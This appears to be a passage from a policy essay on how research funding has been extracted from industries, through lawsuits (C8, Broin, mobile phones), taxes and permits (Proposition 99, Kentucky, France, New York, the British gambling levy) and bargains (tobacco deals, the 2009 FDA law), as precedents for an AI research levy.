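DuPont also gained from the procedure. It faced no injury trials for seven years, and the findings of no probable link ruled out what the district court estimated were tens of thousands of potential lawsuits. Tony Fletcher, another panelist, told Holtcamp that the panel might find no link because there was clear evidence that C8 had no effect, or because the disease was too rare for a study to detect one. The contract treated both situations alike, so a resident could lose the right to sue because too few neighbors had the same illness.

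Businesses objected to how the courts used the panel's conclusions. In *Bartlett v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours and Company*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the trial judge had wrongly prevented DuPont from arguing that a plaintiff's exposure was too low to have caused her cancer. *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology* (2025) disputes the links to kidney cancer and thyroid disease, and points out that the panel's conclusions applied only to the community in the settlement.

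"More likely than not" is also a weaker standard than scientific bodies usually require before they call something a cause, so the panel's findings alone fall short of proven harm. In 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans. It relied mainly on animal studies and evidence about how the chemical affects the body, and rated the direct evidence of cancer in people as limited. Still, in contrast to tobacco, DuPont paid for the research almost two decades before an official body accepted that the chemical causes cancer.

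The C8 settlement is a clear counterexample to the claim that companies pay only after proof, but it may be hard to repeat. Without the panel, each plaintiff would have had to prove general causation with very little evidence from human studies, so a company that knows how much DuPont and its related companies later paid has a reason to refuse the same deal.

### Flight attendants and secondhand smoke

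In *Broin v. Philip Morris*, nonsmoking flight attendants sued the cigarette makers in October 1991 over illnesses they blamed on passengers' smoke. The trial began in June 1997. The attendants had called 52 witnesses and the companies 14 when the two sides settled that October. The companies agreed to pay $300 million for a foundation to sponsor research into detecting and curing diseases caused by cigarette smoke, according to the Florida Third District Court of Appeal's decision in *Ramos v. Philip Morris Companies, Inc.* (1999). They later agreed to pay the attendants' lawyers $49 million in fees and costs.

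Some of the harm was already proven when the attendants sued. The Surgeon General's 1986 report had concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy nonsmokers, and in January 1993 the EPA classified it as a known human carcinogen. But the attendants' case covered 26 diseases and conditions, and the trial judge thought the jury would very likely not have accepted that secondhand smoke can cause all of them. Because the harm was partly proven, *Broin* is weaker support than C8 for the idea that lawsuits are enough.

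The judge put the attendants' overall chances of success at "far less than 50/50" and considered the fraud claims especially weak, because the evidence of deception concerned smokers rather than people near them. Most of the attendants might also have sued too late. One advantage they had over earlier plaintiffs was that nobody could argue they had chosen to smoke.

This weak case produced $300 million for research, more than the Truth Initiative received for its general work a year later. It seems to have done so because both sides could accept research as a form of payment. The case led to the creation of the Flight Attendant Medical Research Institute (FAMRI). According to FAMRI's *History*, the attendants' lawyers, Stanley and Susan Rosenblatt, insisted on medical research, while the companies refused to pay individual attendants. The companies' lawyer told the court that none of them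 had ever compensated an individual plaintiff, and funding a research foundation allowed them to end the trial without changing that.

Individual attendants could still sue for compensation, though not for fraud or punitive damages. The companies agreed not to argue that these claims were filed too late. They also accepted the burden of proving that secondhand smoke does not cause five named diseases, including lung cancer and chronic sinusitis. More than 3,000 attendants sued. One of them, Lynn French, won $5.5 million for chronic sinusitis, but the trial judge reduced the award to $500,000 (*Philip Morris Inc. v. French*, Florida Third District Court of Appeal, 2004). Noreen Marcus, a reporter for Florida Bulldog, counted eleven trials, of which the attendants lost ten.

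Marcus also describes years of complaints about the foundation. Stanley Rosenblatt chaired its board, and his wife was a member. The foundation published a long list of its grants but not the amounts. One lawsuit alleged that it had spent $321,000 on clean air for pets and $8 million on a hospital in Israel, and had given $600,000 to a law professor who supported the Rosenblatts' request for fees. FAMRI neither confirmed nor denied these payments, and a judge dismissed the lawsuit after the foundation argued that private citizens had no right to sue it. In 2012, an investigator for the Florida Bar found no evidence that the foundation had contacted the flight attendants it was meant to help. The foundation's lawyer told Marcus not to "impugn people who have done so much good".

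Some of the attendants' complaints are really about the settlement, which promised research but not treatment. FAMRI's secrecy is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement. The cigarette makers did not run FAMRI, but neither a court nor the attendants could check how it spent the money.

### Was settling worth the price?

The attendants' lawyers had said they would seek more than $5 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tobacco settles in flight attendants case*. The companies paid $349 million, including the lawyers' fees. If they cared only about the average cost of each option, settling made sense when the probability of losing, *p*, was high enough that

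*p* × $5 billion > $349 million

or *p* > 349 ÷ 5,000, which is about 7 percent. A defendant with a 90 percent chance of winning should therefore have settled on these figures, even though it would probably have won. This is the main reason that liability pressure can produce research money without proof. Plaintiffs need a large enough claim and some realistic chance of success, and a chance well below one half may do.

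The calculation leaves out the cost of continuing the trial, which made settling more attractive. It also leaves out the individual claims that survived, which made settling less attractive because the companies were not buying a complete release. If *C* is the further legal cost the companies avoided and *R* is what they expected the surviving claims to cost, the threshold becomes

*p* > ($349 million + *R* − *C*) ÷ $5 billion

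Suppose that *C* was $50 million and *R* was $100 million. The threshold rises only to about 8 percent.

The $5 billion figure matters much more. It was the plaintiffs' demand, and a realistic estimate of the damages could have been far lower. At $1 billion, the original threshold would be about 35 percent. The judge had also split the case into stages, and winning the first stage would not have brought the attendants any damages. Each attendant would then have had to prove her own claim in a Miami court.

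But losing could have hurt the companies beyond the damages. A verdict against them might have encouraged other people who worked around smokers to sue. It would also have come at a bad time, when the companies were fighting the state Medicaid suits and wanted Congress to approve a proposed $368 billion national settlement. Wilson's *Big Tobacco Settles With Nonsmokers* quotes their statement that the *Broin* deal was consistent with that legislation. The 7 percent figure illustrates how a weak case can still be worth settling, but it does not show what odds the companies gave themselves.

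### The mobile phone scare

In late 1992 David Reynard of Florida sued the phone maker NEC and a service provider, GTE Mobilnet, alleging that a mobile phone had contributed to his wife's fatal brain tumor. He then appeared on the television program *Larry King Live*, and shares in mobile phone companies fell. In January 1993 the industry's trade association promised to pay for research into whether phones cause cancer. Its president, Tom Wheeler, acknowledged that people might distrust industry-funded research and asked the government to appoint a panel to review it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Industry to Pay for Research on Cellular Safety* reported.

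The evidence of harm was far weaker than in the C8 case. The FDA said in 1993 that research did not show that phones harm health, but that it could not rule out a risk. In May 1995 a federal judge dismissed Reynard's suit for lack of adequate scientific support (Gregson, 1995, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit That Alleged Relationship Between Phones, Cancer*). The research program continued for several more years and spent about $28 million.

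It lacked the government oversight that Wheeler had requested. *Research and Regulatory Efforts on Mobile Phone Health Issues* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the association had turned down the FDA's offer of a joint program because it feared that bureaucracy would slow the work. At first the association paid its scientific advisers month by month, which made it easy to stop. In 1995 the group became Wireless Technology Research, a nonprofit company formally independent of the association.

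People who followed the program disagreed about whether this was enough. IEEE Spectrum's *Are Mobile Phones Safe?* describes the program as operating at arm's length from the industry. Many of the scientists and officials whom GAO interviewed were more worried about accountability, because the chairman of the board also managed the program day to day and reported to nobody. They questioned his choice of projects and how little research the money had produced. Wheeler had picked the chairman, George Carlo, according to RCR Wireless, but Carlo later co-wrote a book attacking the industry for ignoring signs of danger. In 1999 he had publicized worrying results from two unfinished or unpublished studies, and the lead researcher of one disagreed with his interpretation.

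The industry's next program, in 2000, gave the FDA a role in recommending and reviewing studies. The trade association still made the final decision on which proposals to fund.

This case gives the view only limited support, because the phone companies' money was voluntary. Reynard's lawsuit clearly prompted the promise, but the companies may have feared frightened customers and falling share prices more than damages. A congressman had also asked for a federal report on phone safety on the day the association made its announcement. The episode shows that an unproven allegation can quickly get an industry to spend money on research. It also shows how much control companies can keep over research they fund voluntarily.

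### What plaintiffs still need

Even without proof of harm, each lawsuit needed plaintiffs who could connect an illness or exposure to specific companies. The C8 class had drunk contaminated water from identified sources near one DuPont plant, and a laboratory could measure the chemical in their blood. The flight attendants had diagnosed illnesses and had worked in smoky cabins, and the companies they sued made most of the country's cigarettes. Reynard's wife had used a phone from a known manufacturer.

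A later attempt to obtain another science panel failed on this point. Kevin Hardwick, who did not claim to be ill, sued 3M, DuPont and other companies over traces in his blood of five chemicals from the same family as C8. He asked for medical monitoring and an independent panel to study the chemicals' effects, with findings that would bind all parties, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2024), a business-friendly legal group. He first hoped to represent almost everyone in the United States, and a federal court in Ohio allowed him to represent nearly 12 million people.

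In November 2023 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ordered the case dismissed because Hardwick had not shown which companies made the chemicals in his blood, according to Business Law Today's *Establishing and Challenging Standing in PFAS Litigation*. "Seldom is so ambitious a case filed on so slight a basis," the judges wrote in *Hardwick v. 3M Company*. Hardwick's proposed research could have helped far more people than the C8 panel did. But he could not trace his own exposure to the companies he had sued, because almost everyone had been exposed and the chemicals had many possible sources.

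Lawsuits work best as a way to fund research when a known product has already reached a known group of people. They are poorly suited to funding research on a disaster that has not happened, because nobody can yet sue as its victim. Much of the research that supporters of an AI levy want to fund concerns such disasters.

Settlements also bind only the companies that sign them. DuPont paid for the C8 panel, but other manufacturers of similar chemicals did not have to contribute. The money can run out, too. Marcus found that FAMRI, which began with $300 million, had $75 million in assets by 2016. A research levy would charge the whole industry and could continue as long as the law remained in force.

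## The case that governments can levy first

DuPont and the cigarette makers paid under contracts, which they signed because lawsuits made settling cheaper than continuing to fight. A tax doesn't require companies to agree. Once a government has lawfully imposed one, they owe the money whether or not anyone is suing them. On this view, the obstacle to a research levy is a shortage of votes or legal authority. Proof of harm or a scandal in court can help win votes, but a levy's supporters may succeed without either.

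Governments have raised research money this way through popular votes, ordinary tax laws, and their control of permits and licenses. In two of the cases below, nobody had shown that the product hurt anyone.

### California's voters bypass the legislature

In November 1988, Californians approved Proposition 99 by about 5.6 million votes to 4 million. It required distributors to pay an additional tax of 25 cents on each pack of cigarettes and an equivalent tax on other tobacco products. The state's ballot summary, *Cigarette and Tobacco Tax. Benefit Fund. Initiative Constitutional Amendment and Statute* (1988), forecast revenue of about $600 million in the first full year and a gradual decline after that.

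The measure also fixed how the state would divide the money. The California Tobacco Control Branch's *Legislative Mandate for Tobacco Control* lists 45 percent for hospital and physician services, 20 percent for health education, 5 percent for research and 5 percent for public resources, with 25 percent unallocated. The research share came to 1.25 cents a pack, or about $30 million of the expected $600 million. It funded a new grant program, the Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program, according to CHPRC's *CA Prop 99 Tobacco Tax and Health Protection Act & TRDRP Formation*.

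By then, official bodies had long accepted that tobacco was harmful. Jesse Steinfeld, a former US Surgeon General, and the president of the American Cancer Society's California division both signed the ballot argument in favor, so supporters were clearly relying on medical authority. Lawsuits contributed much less. No state would sue for another six years, and the most damaging company documents were still secret. The journalist Bernice Yeung writes that the industry had not yet lost a major suit by smokers or their families, but this overlooks the Cipollone verdict earlier that year, which an appeals court later overturned.

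Proposition 99 passed even though the cigarette makers spent $21 million campaigning against it. They were already spending heavily on their legal defense, but that doesn't show that litigation led to the measure, because legal costs affect what a company will agree to, and Proposition 99 didn't need the companies' agreement.

The years before the vote give less support to the view that governments can simply levy first. Over the previous 21 years, California legislators had introduced more than 30 bills to raise tobacco taxes, and every one failed. In 1987 Assemblyman Lloyd Connelly proposed most of what later became Proposition 99, but his bill died in committee because he could not find another supporter. Health groups, including the American Lung Association and the California Medical Association, then turned it into a ballot initiative. In 1987 there was good evidence that the legislature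 would never pass such a tax, and there is no federal ballot initiative that could bypass Congress in the same way.

By 1986, though, every state except California and Virginia had raised its tobacco tax at least once since the 1960s, according to Yeung. Legislators across the country were willing to tax cigarettes without waiting for a court ruling. They seldom reserved the money for research, perhaps as much because of their own priorities as because of the industry's power.

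The initiative's drafters had tried to protect the money by requiring a four-fifths vote of the legislature to change the percentages, so once it passed, the industry looked for a way to redirect the money. In December 1988 a lobbying law firm suggested in a memo to the Tobacco Institute that some education money could go to health care for poor women and children, which few politicians would want to oppose. In January an industry strategy memo listed anti-tobacco education and research as "major trouble spots", and in February the Tobacco Institute set out a fuller plan called Project California.

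The timing suited the industry because the state had no budget reserve and the California Medical Association wanted more money for medical care. In 1989 the legislature took about $46 million over two years from education and spent it on medical services for the poor, leaving education with about $230 million. Yeung puts the total diverted over more than five years at about $140 million. The medical association's lobbyist denied any deal with the tobacco companies, and the legislator who carried the bill said he saw no evidence of one.

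An Oakland lawyer, Lee Sanders, sued to get the education money back, and one court partly agreed with him. So litigation did eventually matter to Proposition 99, but the defendant was the state. The money Yeung traces came out of education, not research. But the industry also listed research as a problem, and the same methods could have worked against it.

### Taxes passed by legislatures

Eighteen years earlier, in 1970, Kentucky's legislature had raised the state's cigarette tax from 2.5 to 3 cents a pack and put the extra half cent into a Tobacco Research Trust Fund, according to the Kentucky Office of State Budget Director's *2008-2010 Tax Expenditure Analysis*. The statute, Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Tobacco research-trust fund*, allows the fund to pay for authorized research programs "and for no other purpose". The Surgeon General's committee had reported in 1964, but smokers' lawsuits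 had won nothing by 1970, and no state sued the tobacco companies until 1994.

Half a cent a pack doesn't raise much. In fiscal year 2007, tobacco taxes brought Kentucky's general fund $177.4 million, and the fund received a little over 28 cents of the 30-cent tax on each pack. Even if all of that money had come from cigarettes, the tax would have covered about 625 million packs, and the half cent would have raised roughly $3 million.

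The Kentucky legislature's motive is also unclear. The state grew a great deal of tobacco, and "tobacco research" can mean helping farmers as well as studying disease, so a legislature friendly to growers might have liked the tax. The case shows that lawmakers could earmark a cigarette tax for research long before the states sued, but it doesn't show that they had to defeat the industry to do it. In 2005 Kentucky added another cent a pack for cancer research, which the industry had less reason to welcome. By then the state lawsuits and the 1998 settlement had already weakened the industry, so the later tax is poor evidence of what a legislature can do without such lawsuits or a settlement.

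France's charge on mobile phone masts is a better test of the argument, because nobody had established that the masts made people ill. The country already had a foundation for research into the possible health effects of radio waves. According to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the state and the industry each paid half of the foundation's budget, which was planned at €4.8 million over its first five years. The industry's half was a little under €0.5 million a year.

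In August 2009 an environmental law called for independent monitoring of electromagnetic fields, funded by the operators whose equipment emitted them. In December 2010 a finance law created a surcharge on the annual tax that operators already paid on their radio stations, which include phone masts. *Décret no 2011-1110 du 16 septembre 2011* (Journal officiel, 2011) set the surcharge at 4 percent of that tax and exempted broadcasters. Up to €2 million a year went to ANSES, the national health and safety agency, for research on how the fields affect health, and the rest paid for measuring them.

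Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'ANSES lance un nouvel appel à projet sur l'électrohypersensibilité* reported that the charge brought in €2 million a year for the agency's research grants, including studies of people who attribute their symptoms to electromagnetic fields. The compulsory charge roughly quadrupled what the industry paid for research each year and moved the choice of projects from a jointly funded foundation to a public agency.

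Public worry seems to have been enough reason for the charge. When the government proposed to abolish it in 2018, Cazeneuve and Jerretie (2018), in *Amendement No I-2485*, defended it as a way to reassure people living near masts as operators prepared to build 5G networks. Operators faced some legal risk because residents had taken some of them to court. But the charge came from an environmental law and a budget, and the operators received nothing in exchange for paying it.

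By 2018 the charge was raising €8.4 million a year. Eliaou and Villani (2018), in *Amendement No I-1840*, break this down into €2 million for research, €2.9 million for measurement, and €3.5 million that stayed in the state budget. They argued that abolishing the charge would make taxpayers cover a cost that the operators had been paying. But they never moved their amendment, and Cazeneuve and Jerretie withdrew theirs. The finance law for 2019 ended the charge, according to the official tax bulletin, BOFiP. The same law gave operators a five-year exemption from the underlying tax on new masts in areas with poor coverage.

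The French charge lasted eight years, and repealing it took only a line in a budget. DuPont, however, had to pay for the C8 panel until the panel finished its work. Settlements therefore have an advantage over taxes for funding long research projects.

### Permission to operate a power line

In the 1970s the Power Authority of the State of New York, a state-owned utility, planned a 765-kilovolt transmission line. The state's Public Service Commission held hearings on whether the line's electric and magnetic fields could harm people nearby, which produced 14,000 pages of technical testimony. Scott-Walton, Clark and colleagues reviewed it for the US Department of Energy in *Potential Environmental Effects of 765-kV Transmission Lines* (1979). They concluded that the testimony did not demonstrate a biological hazard from the fields, and that scientists needed to do more research.

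On June 19, 1978, the commission allowed the line to operate on several conditions. One required the authority to contribute up to 2 percent of the line's construction cost to a program of studies on the biological effects of such fields. The commission would decide the exact amount, and its staff had 60 days to propose the studies.

The commission also made some of its safety rules depend on the findings. The authority had to keep new homes out of the area within 125 feet of the line permanently, and within 175 feet for at least seven years. If the studies justified it, the commission could make the wider limit permanent or lift it early. It could also restrict the line's voltage and load if research revealed a danger. The authority was therefore paying for research that might make its line less valuable, which a company would be unlikely to do voluntarily.

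Robert Becker, an orthopedic surgeon who testified at the hearings, had proposed a five-year study with funding of at least $1 million a year, directed by an independent body. In *Comments on “Biological Effects of Power Line Fields”* (1988), Becker recalls that the commission eventually accepted this, but that legal challenges by the utilities and other delays held up the start until 1981. The companies were using the courts to resist a research charge, rather than agreeing to one because someone had sued them. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment dates the program from 1982 to 1986 and puts its cost at $5 million, mostly paid by the state's electric utilities. California later adopted a bill that required its larger utilities to fund a two-year, $2 million project on the same subject.

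The New York program supported 16 research groups. Their work found no effects on reproduction, growth or development, according to the New York State Power Lines Project's *Biological effects of power line fields*. Some studies found small changes in behavior and brain function. The most worrying result was that children with leukemia or brain cancer were more likely to live in homes with stronger magnetic fields.

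That result came from a study of children in Denver, which the Office of Technology Assessment called the most thorough on the question so far. Children in homes with the strongest measured fields had about twice the odds of leukemia as those in homes with the weakest. For all cancers together, the odds were about 30 percent higher. If the fields were the cause, one might expect these odds to rise steadily with field strength, but they did not. The office judged the evidence from all studies too weak for a firm conclusion either way. In 1998 a US government panel classified such fields as possibly carcinogenic, according to *Syrian hamster dermal cell immortalization is not enhanced by power line frequency*.

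New York's regulator made utilities pay while the danger was only suspected, and the money funded some of the best evidence about it. Critics of waiting for proof, such as Casper and colleagues, would hope for this result. The evidence has remained ambiguous, so if the regulator had waited for proven harm, the utilities would still have owed nothing twenty years later.

Becker thought the utilities had gained far too much control over the program. He complained that the advisory panel included no scientist who believed health effects were possible, and that the projects mostly repeated earlier laboratory work instead of measuring the risk to people who lived near power lines. He was not neutral, because he had argued since the hearings that the fields were dangerous. The program's final report also drew attention to the childhood cancer result, which makes it harder to believe his charge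 that its writers set out to minimize the risks. But his complaint about the utilities' influence is plausible, because a regulator can order companies to pay for research without keeping them out of it.

New York's order is weaker evidence than the French charge in two respects. The state owned the power authority, so it was partly charging itself, although the commission planned to apply the same standards to a line proposed by two private utilities. The authority also received permission to switch on its line, and a skeptic could say the research money was part of what it paid for that permission.

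### Britain's gambling levy

Britain's levy on gambling companies is recent and much larger. Before the levy, the Gambling Commission, which licenses operators, required them to give money every year to organizations working on research, education or treatment, but let them choose the amount. Much of the research money went through charities such as GambleAware.

Ministers had long had the power to replace this system. The UK government's *The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* (2025) rely on a power in the Gambling Act 2005, passed about twenty years before the levy began. The previous government held a consultation in late 2023, its successor published a plan in November 2024, and both Houses of Parliament approved the regulations. The levy began on April 6, 2025, without a settlement or court order. The delay suggests that legal authority is not enough, and that a tolerated voluntary scheme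 can delay a compulsory one for decades.

The levy is a percentage of gross gambling yield, which is roughly what an operator keeps after paying out winnings. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* lists these rates:

| Type of business | Rate |
|---|---|
| Online operators and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Bingo halls, adult gaming centers and racecourse bookmakers | 0.2% |
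| Family arcades, pool betting, gaming machine suppliers and society lotteries | 0.1% |

Half the proceeds go to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research. An online operator therefore pays 0.22 percent of its yield for research, or £2.20 for every £1,000 it keeps from gamblers. Society lotteries pay on a slightly different base, and the National Lottery is exempt. An operator that doesn't pay can lose its license, according to the Gambling Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy* (2025). Donations to charity no longer count toward what an operator owes.

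British officials already accepted that gambling does serious damage, so in that sense the harm was proven. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research had estimated the fiscal cost of problem gambling at around £1.4 billion a year. But some of the causal questions that tobacco researchers had settled by 1964 were still open for gambling, including how far the products themselves were responsible. Will Prochaska, who directs the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, said that the industry had always been comfortable with studies of what makes individual gamblers vulnerable, but less so with studies of its advertising and products.

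The levy raised more than the forecast £90 million to £100 million a year. The minister Ian Murray (2025) reported just under £120 million in a written statement to Parliament on *Tuesday 2nd December 2025*. The research share for 2025–26 is £22.1 million, according to *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that manages most of the research money. A fifth of £120 million would be £24 million. The difference may come from refunds, because the Gambling Commission later decided that operators owed the levy only on revenue from customers in Great Britain and began returning the rest.

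In May 2026 UKRI launched a research center led by the universities of Glasgow, Sheffield and Swansea and King's College London. The levy has also funded 19 research partnerships and 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence. The change of system went less smoothly for other services. GambleAware closed at the end of March 2026, and its chief executive warned a parliamentary committee about fragmented services and late funding decisions (Hargrave, 2026, *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware*).

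The center's independence was also in dispute before it opened. UKRI's June 2025 call for applicants required partnerships with outside organizations and listed industry as a possible partner. Prochaska told Times Higher Education that the research themes and the original conflict-of-interest policy could have come from the gambling companies (*Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy*, 2025). UKRI updated the call seven times. It explained that applicants did not have to work with the gambling industry and could do so only when the research could not be done well otherwise. It now describes the center as free of industry involvement.

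Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, suggested that researchers who had taken industry money should normally wait five years before they could apply for levy money. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, replied that he could hardly think of a gambling researcher whom GambleAware had never funded. By the time Britain made payment compulsory, the industry's voluntary funding had reached almost everyone with the experience to use the levy, a drawback of waiting that is unrelated to proof of harm or lawsuits.

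### Small sums and captive industries

Critics can accept all of these cases and still doubt that we can learn much from them about a serious levy, partly because of the amount of money involved.

| Charge | Source of leverage | Harm officially accepted first? | Money for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 1970 | Tax law | Yes | About $3 million a year at 2007 sales |
| New York, 1978 | Permit | No | About $1 million a year for five years |
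| California, 1988 | Ballot | Yes | About $30 million a year (forecast) |
| France, 2011 | Tax law | No | Up to €2 million a year |
| Britain, 2025 | License | Largely | £22.1 million in 2025–26 |

The sums are small next to what donors already spend on AI safety. California's $30 million would be about 7 percent of what Coefficient Giving alone gave in 2025, by Manifund's estimate.

But lawsuits did not produce much more for research. The Truth Initiative had $25 million a year to cover both research and its other general work. A decade earlier, California expected its tax to raise $30 million a year for research alone, from one state. The flight attendants' $300 million is the largest sum from a lawsuit here, and California's tax would have matched it in ten years if revenue had held steady. The whole tax was also large, at $600 million a year, and cigarette companies spent $21 million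 trying to stop it. Most of the revenue went to purposes other than research. If the drafters had given research 20 percent and education 5 percent, research would have received $120 million a year.

For people who want a levy as a precaution, the amounts in the table are more worrying. The two charges that came before official acceptance of harm raised only a million or two a year for research, while the two that raised more than $20 million came after it. Five cases cannot establish a rule, and Kentucky's tax was small even though the harm was proven. Still, it is reasonable to expect lawmakers to impose a modest charge on the basis of suspicion but want stronger evidence for a large one. The cases suggest that governments can compel research funding without proof or lawsuits, but in none of them did a government raise a large amount that way.

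The other objection is that these industries could not leave. A power line or a phone mast has to stand near the people who use it. AI companies can move staff and computers to another state or country, so a legislature may be afraid to charge them.

Most of the charges applied to local sales, which made them hard to avoid by moving. California taxed cigarettes when distributors sold them in the state, wherever they were made. Britain's levy applies to revenue from customers who are physically in Great Britain. An online casino can put its offices and servers almost anywhere and will still owe 1.1 percent of what it keeps from gamblers there, the highest rate in the scheme. A levy on AI companies' sales to local customers would be similarly hard to avoid by moving, though a levy on the computers used for training would be much easier to avoid.

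A company could still refuse to serve a place that charged it. That threat is weak in a large market and stronger in a small one, and gambling companies stayed in Britain despite a levy of about 1 percent. The British regulator can also take away the license that gambling operators need to do business, a penalty most governments lack over AI companies. Without a license requirement, a legislature would have to collect an AI levy as an ordinary tax or create a duty to register and pay, as New York has done with its charge on AI developers.

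The French case suggests that AI companies are more likely to escape a levy because the government wants something from them than because they can move abroad. France's mobile operators could not move their masts abroad, but the government wanted better phone coverage, and the law that exempted new masts from tax also ended the research charge. Cigarette makers and casinos have little comparable to offer a government. AI companies can offer investment and data centers, so a legislature might spare them even if it could tax them easily.

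## The case that companies pay when they get something in return

A government that wants something from an industry may spare it a charge, as France seems to have done with its mobile operators. Companies can also want something that only the government can give them, and on this view they will accept a compulsory charge if what they get is worth more to them than the charge. They might want protection from lawsuits, quicker decisions from a regulator, more predictable rules, or an advantage over their competitors. Proven harm and lawsuits then matter mainly because they make legal protection more valuable.

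### The national tobacco deal of 1997

On June 20, 1997, a group of state attorneys general announced a deal with the cigarette makers to settle the lawsuits of 41 states and Puerto Rico. The deal required changes to federal law, so only Congress could put it into effect. Its text, which appears in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Tobacco Industry-State Attorneys General Settlement of June 20, 1997* (1997), committed the companies to pay $368.5 billion over the first 25 years.

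Of this, $25 billion would have gone to medical research on tobacco over eight years. A presidential commission would have chosen the research. Its members were to include public health experts, attorneys general and the lawyers who had sued on behalf of addicted smokers, with no seat reserved for the companies. Another $100 million a year would have paid for research on how to prevent people from starting to smoke and help smokers quit. The $25 billion alone was 100 times what the Truth Initiative later received for all its general work.

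In return, the companies wanted limits on what they could lose in court. The deal would have ended the state suits and class actions and banned new ones. Smokers could still have sued individually, but could not have won punitive damages for the companies' past conduct. Each year, the companies together would have paid successful plaintiffs at most a third of that year's base payment under the deal, or about $5 billion once the base payment reached $15 billion.

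The companies could also have subtracted 80 cents of every dollar they paid to plaintiffs from what they owed under the deal. In a year with $5 billion in awards, they would have paid only $1 billion extra, and the other $4 billion would have come out of money meant for the states and public health programs.

The deal offered cigarette makers these protections for signing and would have penalized them for refusing. A company that refused would still have owed a fee for the public health programs. It would also have had to put 150 percent of the rest of its normal share into a reserve for possible court judgments and wait 35 years to recover whatever was left.

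Tobacco's opponents in Congress saw the offer as a sign of weakness and demanded more, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Back to Court Cases on Tobacco*. A bill from Senator John McCain raised the price to $516 billion. It also reserved 22 percent of the money for biomedical research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*. That share would have been about $114 billion over 25 years.

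McCain's bill originally limited the companies' legal costs to $8 billion a year. On May 21, 1998, senators refused, by 61 votes to 37, to set aside an amendment that removed this limit, as the Seattle Times' *Tobacco Bill Suffers Setback Over Liability-Limit Vote* (1998) reported. The companies spent $40 million on advertisements in which they called the bill a huge tax increase. On June 17, senators voted 57 to 42 to end debate, three short of the 60 votes the bill needed.

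The companies had already refused to support the bill because of its price before Congress took away what they were paying for, according to the Media Awareness Project's *Anti-Smoking Bill Hits Snag In Senate*, so that loss may not explain why the bill failed. Time's *Up in Smoke* emphasizes the coming elections. Republican senators had seen a poll, partly funded by the industry, in which voters opposed the bill by 57 percent to 34. Senator Mitch McConnell also told the majority leader that the companies had promised to run advertisements defending Republicans who voted against it.

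Fifty-seven of the 100 senators were willing to proceed without the industry's consent, which might support the view that governments can levy first. But the bill was further from becoming law than that vote suggests, because the Republican leaders of the House also wanted to avoid a fight with their own voters before the elections.

Five months later, the companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement, a smaller deal that did not need Congress.

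| | National deal, June 1997 | McCain bill, June 1998 | Master Settlement Agreement, November 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payments over 25 years** | $368.5 billion | $516 billion | $206 billion |
| **Money for research** | $25 billion, plus $100 million a year | About $114 billion | A share of $250 million |
| **Protection from lawsuits** | State suits and class actions ended, annual costs capped | Cap effectively lost in the Senate | State and local government suits ended |

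The companies paid less and got less protection than in the 1997 deal, as the bargaining view would predict. But while total payments fell by about a third, including the $40 billion that four states won in separate settlements, research money fell by at least 99 percent. The attorneys general could get most of the money without Congress, and they evidently fought harder to keep other parts of the deal than the research money.

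### Philip Morris and the 2009 law

When the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, Philip Morris opposed it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency had no such authority, and the next year the company published a paper supporting a law that would give the FDA that authority. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) explains the apparent reversal. Existing law let the FDA approve only safe and effective products, so Philip Morris feared the agency would have to ban cigarettes. The company wanted separate rules that would keep them legal and make regulation more predictable.

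The 2009 law gave Philip Morris much of what it wanted. It barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero. It prohibited other flavorings but exempted menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of a $70 billion market, and many observers thought this was in exchange for the company's support. Regulation could also improve the company's image. *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (UCSF, 2005) reports that in the company's market research, 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) warned that this might eventually protect the company from lawsuits as well.

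Philip Morris's competitors objected that the law would protect it from them. Philip Morris had about half of the US market, and R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard together had 38 percent. If nobody could advertise much, smokers would tend to stay with the brands they knew. Oneindia (2007) reported that some critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". A Reynolds spokesman told Convenience Store News, in *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, that the bill was the most anticompetitive to pass Congress in decades. By September 2009, Reynolds, Lorillard and four other companies were asking a federal court for an injunction, according to the U.S. government's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2009).

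These companies owed the new user fees whether they liked the law or not. A government may therefore need only one powerful company's support to impose a charge on a whole industry. That makes a bargain easier to reach, but the largest company might agree to a research levy because the law creating it holds back smaller competitors.

*Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009), a critique of the law, argues that such bargains have usually been worse for the public than they seemed. The 1965 law that put warnings on cigarette packs also stopped states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising. When Congress took cigarette commercials off television and radio, broadcasters no longer had to air free anti-smoking messages, which had been affecting viewers more than the commercials did. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks think public health groups could have won a stricter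 law in 2009, because the groups had negotiated its main terms years earlier, when Congress and the president were less sympathetic.

Supporters of the compromise believed that no law could pass without one. The history partly supports them: even with Philip Morris's backing, the bill passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008 but did not become law either time. Glantz and his coauthors reply that Congress banned smoking on airline flights despite fierce industry opposition. That is a fair counterexample, although a smoking ban on planes threatened cigarette sales much less than full regulation did.

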